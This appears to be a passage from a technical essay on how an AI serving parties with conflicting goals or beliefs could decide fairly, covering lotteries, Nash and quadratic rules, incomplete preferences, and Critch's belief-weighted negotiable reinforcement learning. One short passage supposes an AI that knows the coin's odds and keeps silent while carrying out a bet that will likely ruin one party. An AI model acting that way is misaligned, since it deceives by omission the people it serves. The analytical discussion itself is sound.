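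For example, suppose that both baselines are 0 and that the AI is equally likely to face Dai's choice or to have no choice, in which case the paperclip agent gets 1 and the staple agent gets 0.2. If the agents wait to learn which case they are in before using Nash's rule, the paperclip agent expects 0.75 and the staple agent expects 0.35. If they use the rule beforehand, the AI makes up for the paperclip agent's possible good luck by giving it only a 10% chance of getting its way in Dai's choice. Each agent then expects 0.55, so the staple agent will want to settle early and the paperclip agent will want to wait.

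### Where the quadratic rule comes from

Unlike Garrabrant, who starts from a formula, Epstein and Segal start from axioms. They keep continuity, the strong form of the Pareto principle and Harsanyi's assumption that each individual is VNM-rational, but for the AI they replace independence with two other conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. If the AI finds two lotteries $L$ and $L'$ equally good, it must be indifferent between $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)L'$ and $(1-\alpha)L + \alpha L'$. If paperclips and staples are equally good, a one-third chance of paperclips (and otherwise staples) is as good as a two-thirds chance. Independence would also require both gambles to be as good as paperclips for certain.

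The second condition, a preference for randomising, contradicts independence. If the AI finds two lotteries equally good, but one party strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, then the AI strictly prefers a fair coin toss between them. Epstein and Segal prove that all these conditions hold exactly when the AI ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the parties' expected utilities,

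$$W = \sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,u_iu_j + \sum_i b_i\,u_i,$$

that always rises when one party gains and none loses, and that favours even mixtures.

Mixture symmetry can't be extended to three lotteries without making it worthless to toss a coin between equally good options. Suppose the AI had to be indifferent whenever we swapped the probabilities of two lotteries in a mixture of three equally good ones. We could then let the third be the same as the second, and every mixture of the first two would have to be equally good. Mixture symmetry also makes sense only for chances. Someone who likes a bottle of wine and a steak equally may well be indifferent between a one-third chance and a two-thirds chance of getting the wine instead of the steak, but needn't be indifferent between a third of the bottle with two-thirds of the steak and the reverse.

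Nash's rule and geometric rationality are both quadratic with two parties, since each multiplies one party's utility by the other's, but not with three. For example, if one option gives three people 2 each and another gives them 1, 1 and 8, both products are 8. A lottery with a three-quarters chance of the equal option scores about 10.7, while one with a three-quarters chance of the unequal option scores about 10.2. Epstein and Segal would call this preference a bias, because the AI had judged the two options equally good. A defender of the product could answer that the first lottery is better for two of the three people, and that this is a reason to prefer it.

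The symmetric version of the quadratic rule is equivalent to squaring the average expected utility and subtracting a multiple of the variance in expected utility between the parties. For two parties the multiple is $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the rule approaches a plain sum. A designer who doesn't want symmetry has to choose many more numbers, because the axioms don't determine them. For ten parties, the general quadratic needs 65, compared with 10 for a weighted sum.

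### A range of weights

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, describe a family of rules with weighted sums at one end and maximin at the other. The AI rescales each party's utilities so that its worst possible outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Instead of one list of weights, it has a whole set of lists, $\mathcal{M}$, and it scores each option by the lowest weighted sum that any of them gives:

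$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{M}} \; \big(w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n\big).$$

If $\mathcal{M}$ contains a single list of weights, the rule is a weighted sum. If it contains every possible list, the lowest sum always puts all the weight on whoever is worst off, so the rule is maximin.

Suppose the paperclip agent's weight may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to the staple agent. Certain paperclips and certain staples then each score 0.4. The fair coin scores 0.5, so the AI strictly prefers it. But war scores only 0.3, so an AI without a coin would ruin one of the agents rather than choose war. The designer can prevent this only by widening the range. At 0.3 to 0.7, war ties with victory for either agent, and with a wider range the AI prefers war.

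The fairness axiom behind this family requires only that a fair toss between two sure outcomes be at least as good as one of them, which every weighted sum satisfies. Kurata and Nakamura also keep a restricted form of independence, which covers only mixtures with a sure outcome in problems where all the parties have the same utility function. Removing that restriction leaves only weighted sums. Requiring the AI to welcome every way of hedging between two outcomes, not just fair tosses, leaves only maximin. A designer can therefore favor efficiency by strengthening independence or equality by strengthening the fairness axiom. If the designer strengthens neither, the balance depends on the width of the range.

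Because of the rescaling, a new possible outcome can change what the AI does even if that outcome never happens. Suppose the new outcome is as far below failure for the paperclip agent as failure is below success, while the staple agent thinks it no worse than failure. On the new scale, an ordinary failure is worth 0.5 to the paperclip agent. Maximin now gives that agent a one-third chance of success instead of one half, and an AI whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 makes only staples. Kurata and Nakamura accept such effects, since their axioms require stable rankings only when a new outcome leaves everyone's best and worst outcomes unchanged.

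### Leaving some comparisons open

All these rules assign a number to every lottery they consider, so they can compare any two of those lotteries, but they violate independence. A designer could instead keep independence and give up completeness. Suppose the AI prefers one lottery to another only if at least one agent prefers it and neither agent objects. With a baseline of (0.3, 0.3), the AI prefers any lottery with $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7 over the war. It has no preference between any two of these lotteries, because one agent's gain is the other's loss. It also has no preference between the war and getting paperclips for certain.

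If the designer adds a rule that the AI must leave things as they are unless it prefers the alternative, the AI harms nobody. When it has no coin, it stays out of the war. This no longer leads to a contradiction, because the AI can decline to choose either victory over the war without ranking the war above either one. The drawback is that the AI's preferences barely constrain how fair it is. They allow it to choose $p = 0.3$ every time, which gives the staple agent the whole gain from peace, so the most important decision is left to whoever writes the rule for picking among the permitted lotteries.

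Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still can't decide when we add a dollar to the egg. Suppose an AI can try to make either paperclips or staples, and each attempt would succeed with probability 0.98. Raising the chance for staples to 0.981 breaks the tie for an AI that gives the two goals equal weight, but an AI with incomplete preferences still has no preference between the two attempts.

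Critics of incomplete preferences object that they can lead an AI through a series of trades that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose the AI holds the fair coin, worth (0.5, 0.5), and trades it for a lottery worth (0.7, 0.3), since it doesn't prefer either. It then trades the lottery for a coin that fails 1% of the time, worth (0.495, 0.495), again without going against any preference. Both agents are now worse off than they were with the original coin. The AI can avoid this by remembering the options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them. If it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one, this policy never forces it to act against its preferences.

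The example bears on a long dispute in AI safety, where many writers have claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a plan that is worse by its own standards. The results they usually cite don't show this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that satisfy the four axioms and isn't about losing trades. Dutch book arguments, which are about sure losses from bets, constrain an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern plans that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness. Each axiom also has an argument based on sequences of trades, but the one for completeness works only if the agent has no policy like the one above. A capable AI could therefore have incomplete preferences without following a plan that is worse by its own standards. This doesn't settle whether anyone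 should want such an AI to divide the universe.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommended something similar for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as allocating scarce medical care. He began from results in population ethics in which several attractive principles together rank possible worlds in a circle. He proposed letting the system leave some comparisons undecided, or hold them with a probability, such as being 70% sure that one world is better. He proved that at least two of the principles must be left undecided, because if only one is, the others and transitivity together settle the comparisons it left open.

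Something very similar is true of Dai's agents. Suppose the AI ranks the fair coin above the war and the war at least as high as guaranteed staples, but leaves the war and guaranteed paperclips unranked. It then prefers the coin to staples, so by independence it prefers paperclips to staples and also paperclips to the coin. Since it prefers the coin to the war, it must prefer paperclips to the war too, which settles the comparison the designer tried to leave open, against the staple agent. The AI therefore has to leave the war unranked against both staples and paperclips.

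A designer who finds this AI too indecisive can let it rank more pairs of options. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2010) studies groups in which society and its members each have a set of possible utility functions instead of one. An AI like this could have a range of weights and act only when every weighting in the range agrees. But if the ratio of the two agents' weights varies only between 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, each agent always has at least a third of the total weight. Every weighting then ranks guaranteed paperclips above the war, which scores only 0.3, and the AI harms the staple agent. To prevent this, the range has to include weights of 0.3 or less for each agent, as it did for Kurata and Nakamura's rule.

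### Lotteries for language models

Researchers have recently studied randomised choice for a language model that serves people who disagree. Developers usually ask people which of two responses they prefer, fit a single score to the answers, and train the model to score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a single score forces the responses into a ranking even when majority preferences form a cycle. If three groups of equal size rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

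One alternative is to choose a maximal lottery. Let $m(x,y)$ be the share of people who prefer response $x$ to response $y$, minus the share who prefer $y$. A lottery $\pi$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\sum_{x,y} \pi(x)\,q(y)\,m(x,y) \ge 0.$$

So, on average, a response drawn from $\pi$ never loses to one drawn from any rival lottery. For the three groups above, the maximal lottery gives each response a one-third chance. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that language models should aim for such lotteries, partly because they need only pairwise comparisons and still work when majority preferences form a circle. Nash learning from human feedback is a training method with a closely related target, the model that does best against its strongest rival. Its name refers to Nash equilibrium, not to Nash's bargaining rule.

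Maximal lotteries don't protect minorities, though. If some response beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. With 51 people who want paperclips and 49 who want staples, the AI makes only paperclips, as it would if it maximised a sum of the two groups' utilities with those weights. With equal numbers, every lottery is maximal, including one that makes paperclips with certainty. Dai's agents need a coin flip because each has something to lose, and the method doesn't guarantee them one, since it randomises to deal with conflicting majorities.

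Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found a practical version of this problem when they used maximal lotteries to compare whole models. The lotteries were very sensitive to differences between people, and could favour models that did badly for particular groups of users or on particular tasks. Their remedy, the robust lottery, moves some way towards maximin by optimising the worst result over plausible shifts in the preference data. On large datasets it gave more reliable win rates across the people comparing the models. But a win rate measures how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, so a group could do well on that measure and still be worse off than if neither model existed.

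## What changes when the parties disagree about the facts?

In nearly every example so far, the parties agree on the probabilities. They disagree in the second example of Dai's September 2008 post. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and the next day they can try combinations for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each thinks a different combination is 90% likely to be right, because the AIs have different priors, the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence.

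If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ utils. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each guess a 45% chance of being right. A try is then worth 1.35 utils, and keeping the money is worth 2, so the merged AI keeps the money. Each original AI would rather have 2.7 utils than 2, so they refuse to merge.

No other way of combining the beliefs would help. A try is worth its cost only if the guess is more than two-thirds likely to be right, and no single set of beliefs can give two different combinations more than two-thirds each. Yet the merged AI isn't clearly making a mistake. Trying both guesses costs dollars worth 4 utils, and the safe holds only 3. If we can add the two AIs' utils together, they are certain to lose overall, although each expects to gain.

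### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's beliefs differ, as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* recounts. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes the consequence as dictatorship, meaning that a planner who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference can take only one person's preferences into account.

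Suppose the AI has one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, and Dai's two agents disagree about a coin. The paperclip agent thinks it is 90% likely to land heads, and the staple agent thinks 10%. The AI could make paperclips on heads and nothing on tails. Or it could use a random number generator that both agents trust, and make paperclips with probability 0.9. The paperclip agent is indifferent between these plans because it sees a 0.9 chance of paperclips in each. The staple agent is also indifferent because neither plan makes staples. By Pareto indifference, the AI must be indifferent too, so if it gives paperclips any weight, it must think heads 90% likely. By the same argument, if it gives staples any weight, it must think heads 10% likely. It can't believe both, so it has to ignore one of the agents. A disagreement between 90% and 89% would have the same effect.

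The problem remains even when beliefs are vaguer. Nakamura lets people and the planner treat some probability estimates as more plausible than others and leave some options unranked. The planner still has to ignore somebody unless at least one estimate is among the most plausible for everyone.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, blames the Pareto principle because it gives an agreement the same weight whether or not people agree for the same reasons. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds voting rule because each camp believes that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side.

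The paperclip agent and the staple agent would do the same if they were more optimistic. Suppose each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning the war, instead of 30%. Both would prefer the war to a fair coin flip, so the Pareto principle requires the AI to prefer it too, although they can't both win. By the agents' own estimates, the baseline is (0.6, 0.6), and no lottery with agreed odds can give both of them at least 0.6.

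### Judging each party's interests by its own beliefs

An AI can keep the Pareto principle if it gives up having a single set of beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how such an AI must behave. He was thinking of rival nations that might share a powerful AI. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same result, and both papers illustrate it with an example about a cake.

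Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. To each of them, the whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

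An AI with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Whatever the colour, it gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is more than twice Bob's, gives Bob the whole cake if his is more than twice hers, and otherwise splits it. If one weight is exactly twice the other, the AI can choose by colour, but only between splitting the cake and giving it all to the person with the larger weight, so the other person never expects more than 20.

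To find the right rule, let $P_j(o)$ be the probability that party $j$ gives to the AI's observing $o$. By party $j$'s own beliefs, a policy $\pi$, which takes the action $\pi(o)$ after observing $o$, is worth

$$V_j(\pi) = \sum_o P_j(o)\,E_j[U_j \mid o, \pi(o)].$$

The AI can still toss a coin between policies at odds that both parties accept, so the set of attainable pairs $(V_1, V_2)$ is convex. The supporting-line argument then applies as before, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$ for some non-negative weights. Grouping this sum by observation gives

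$$\sum_o \Big( w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o, \pi(o)] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o, \pi(o)] \Big).$$

The AI's choice about a red cake affects only the term for red, so the AI can maximise each term separately. Once it has observed $o$, it should therefore act with weights $w_1P_1(o)$ and $w_2P_2(o)$, which are the parties' original weights multiplied by the probability each party gave to $o$. It judges what is good for each party by that party's beliefs. After a series of observations, it uses the probability each party gave to the whole series, given the actions the AI took.

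If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. Giving the cake to Alice then scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, giving it to Alice would have scored 18 and the AI would have split it. If they had agreed about the colour, the ratio would not have changed, and the rule would have been the same as Harsanyi's, which keeps the weights fixed.

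The weights change as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Critch proves that the AI acts like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice is right about the facts and her utility function is the one to maximise, and in the other, both are true of Bob. That agent maximises expected utility, so the AI satisfies independence when it compares mixtures of whole policies at agreed odds. But the AI has no single probability that the cake is red, because it uses 90% when it considers Alice's interests and 10% when it considers Bob's.

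### An agent on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent that follows this rule. The agent moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. Party 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that 20% of moves fail and send the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers computed a policy with an approximate planning method that used 331 sample belief states, then ran it in each party's version of the world.

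In the world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Party 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and party 2 had given it 0.8, so eight successes cut party 2's relative weight to $0.8^8$, about 17% of what it had been, and by frame 9 the agent had turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Party 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. If party 1 had allowed a 1% chance of failure, it would have kept a twentieth of its relative weight, and about 14 successful moves would have restored the rest.

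Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect at each point, using 100 simulated runs in the world that party believed in. Party 2 thought it had a good chance until the agent turned at frame 9, when its expectations dropped sharply. Party 1 would have known after one move that it had lost. Two runs on a small grid can confirm that the agent settles bets as the theorem predicts, but not that a real loser would accept the loss. Critch and Russell think that such bets could make negotiations more successful if the parties still honour the contract after one has lost.

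### Paperclips if heads, staples if tails

Return to the coin that the paperclip agent thinks is 90% likely to land heads and the staple agent thinks is 90% likely to land tails. Judged by each agent's own beliefs, the AI's plans are worth:

| Plan | Paperclip agent | Staple agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always paperclips | 1 | 0 |
| Always staples | 0 | 1 |
| Paperclips if heads, staples if tails | 0.9 | 0.9 |
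| Staples if heads, paperclips if tails | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The disagreement gives the straight frontier a new corner at (0.9, 0.9), far above the baseline of (0.3, 0.3). A weighted-sum AI chooses the plan at that corner as its single best if neither agent's starting weight is more than nine times the other's. If the weights start equal and the coin lands heads, they become 9 to 1, so the AI strictly prefers to make paperclips. The AI doesn't need a rule for ties, and the designer doesn't have to write the coin into its goals. There is also no other plan that both agents would prefer to this one.

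A slight disagreement can be enough. If each agent gives its favoured side 51%, the corner is at (0.51, 0.51), so the starting weights must be as close to equal as they were when wire hooks were worth 0.51 to each agent. Equal weights still select this plan if paperclips succeed with probability 0.99 and staples with probability 0.98.

But whether disagreement helps depends on what the agents disagree about. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks heads is 90% likely and the staple agent thinks it is 91% likely. With equal starting weights, the AI makes staples on heads and paperclips on tails, because the staple agent gives heads a slightly higher probability than the paperclip agent does. By their own beliefs, the paperclip agent expects a utility of 0.1, well below its baseline, and the staple agent expects 0.91. The only other corners of the frontier are (1, 0), where the AI makes only paperclips,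 and (0, 1), where it makes only staples, so no weights guarantee that both agents do at least as well as their baselines.

Critch acknowledges that the rule ignores what each party could get without a deal (its best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Where the frontier is flat, he suggests altering the parties' utility functions slightly to make it curve. A slight change wouldn't be enough for Dai's agents, because the AI would have to treat a half share of the universe as worth more than 0.5 to each agent, when it is worth nothing to either.

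The parties may also lie about their beliefs. If both agents really think heads is 90% likely, the staple agent can claim to think it is 91% likely. An AI with equal starting weights then makes staples on heads and paperclips on tails, so both agents really expect the staple agent to succeed with 90% probability and the paperclip agent with 10%. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that a full theory of negotiation would have to solve.

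### Is anybody harmed?

When each agent is 90% sure the coin will land on its own side, the bet passes the no-harm constraint, since each expects 0.9 from the bet and 0.3 from the war. But only one agent can win the bet, so their real chances can't add up to 1.8. Anyone who thinks heads has probability $h$ will think the paperclip agent's chance is $h$ and the staple agent's is $1-h$. If the coin is fair, neither is worse off than in the war. If the paperclip agent is right about the coin, the staple agent has traded a 30% chance for a 10% one.

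So the no-harm constraint has to specify whose probabilities count. For a bargainer, each party's own probabilities matter, because they determine whether that party will sign or try to stop the project. An altruist has reason to use the best available estimate, because being confident doesn't make the staple agent better off. The bet is also an odd sort of cooperation, since each agent accepts it believing that the other is making a bad mistake.

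The difference matters more if the AI knows more than the parties. Suppose it has examined the coin and knows that heads is 90% likely. If it says nothing, it carries out a bet knowing that the staple agent will probably be ruined. If it tells them and they believe it, they agree about the odds and the corner at (0.9, 0.9) disappears. "Paperclips if heads, staples if tails" is then worth 0.9 to the paperclip agent and 0.1 to the staple agent, so the original conflict returns.

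Critch and Russell assume that the parties already know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own, which they call a "persistent disagreement". If one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't, Critch expects them to trade, with the less informed party perhaps giving up some weight in return for information. This answers the objection that the AI exploits hidden knowledge, but a party can still lose because it reasons badly from evidence that everyone has.

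Over time, such a party can lose nearly all its weight. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and one party says 60% while the other says 50%. After 500 observations, the better forecaster's relative weight will typically have grown more than 20,000-fold. People who are bad at predicting what an AI will see would lose influence over its goals as well as its beliefs. The parties could limit how far the weights shift, but when the limit took effect, they would give up bets they all wanted to make. Under Critch's theorem, an AI that must respect every unanimous preference cannot avoid this shift in weights.

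### Counting only agreement about the odds

Several economists conclude that the AI shouldn't respect every unanimous preference. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the relevant events. Pivato and Tchouante report that society must then maximise a weighted sum of utilities, using a weighted average of people's beliefs. Dai's merged AI does this, and it can ignore the two original AIs' shared wish to try their guesses because they disagree about which guess is right. This defends the merged AI's decision but gives the original AIs no reason to merge.

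Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Pivato and Tchouante describe "complementary ignorance", where people give an event the same probability only because each lacks what another knows. Suppose a treasure is in the north, south, east or centre of an island. One person knows that it is in the north or the centre, and gives the north 75%. Another knows that it is in the south or the centre, and gives the south 75%. Both would bet that the treasure isn't in the centre, because both give that a 75% chance, and the restricted principle supports the bet. But if they combined what they know, they could work out that the treasure is in the centre.

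Averaging the two people's probabilities hides this, because it gives the centre only 25%. A geometric average multiplies the probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. It gives the centre 100%, because it rules out any place that either person has ruled out. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) makes the same point about a horse race, but adds that people may hold different beliefs for reasons other than different information.

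Pivato and Tchouante propose restricting the principle to events on which people with very different beliefs will nearly agree. Two forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but as long as their probabilities vary smoothly, both will assign a probability of nearly one half to a late decimal digit being even, and they will agree more closely the later the digit is. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea to explain why we can assign odds to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. Private information hardly matters either, because learning that tomorrow will be warm barely changes the odds on the digit.

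They prove that, under mild conditions, society respects unanimous preferences about such gambles exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities, though some weights may be zero. The theorem doesn't constrain society's beliefs, and they think this is right because working out what is true is a different problem from deciding how much each person's interests count. A separate condition on beliefs applies only when plans have the same two possible outcomes and everyone agrees which outcome is better. For ordinary expected-utility maximisers, this condition makes society's beliefs a weighted average of the individuals' beliefs.

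An earlier version of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* reports that Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject this separation of beliefs from utilities. Sprumont keeps the full Pareto principle and accepts that society's decisions will no longer fit one set of beliefs and one utility function. Critch's rule has the same drawback, which parties who must all consent to an AI may be willing to accept.

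Restricting the principle protects an AI from spurious unanimity but doesn't resolve Dai's original conflict. The paperclip agent and the staple agent can agree to make paperclips if a late digit of tomorrow's temperature is even and staples if it is odd. Both think even and odd are about equally likely, and both prefer this plan to the war. Because they agree about the odds, even the restricted versions of the principle apply, and the conflict is the same as with a fair coin.
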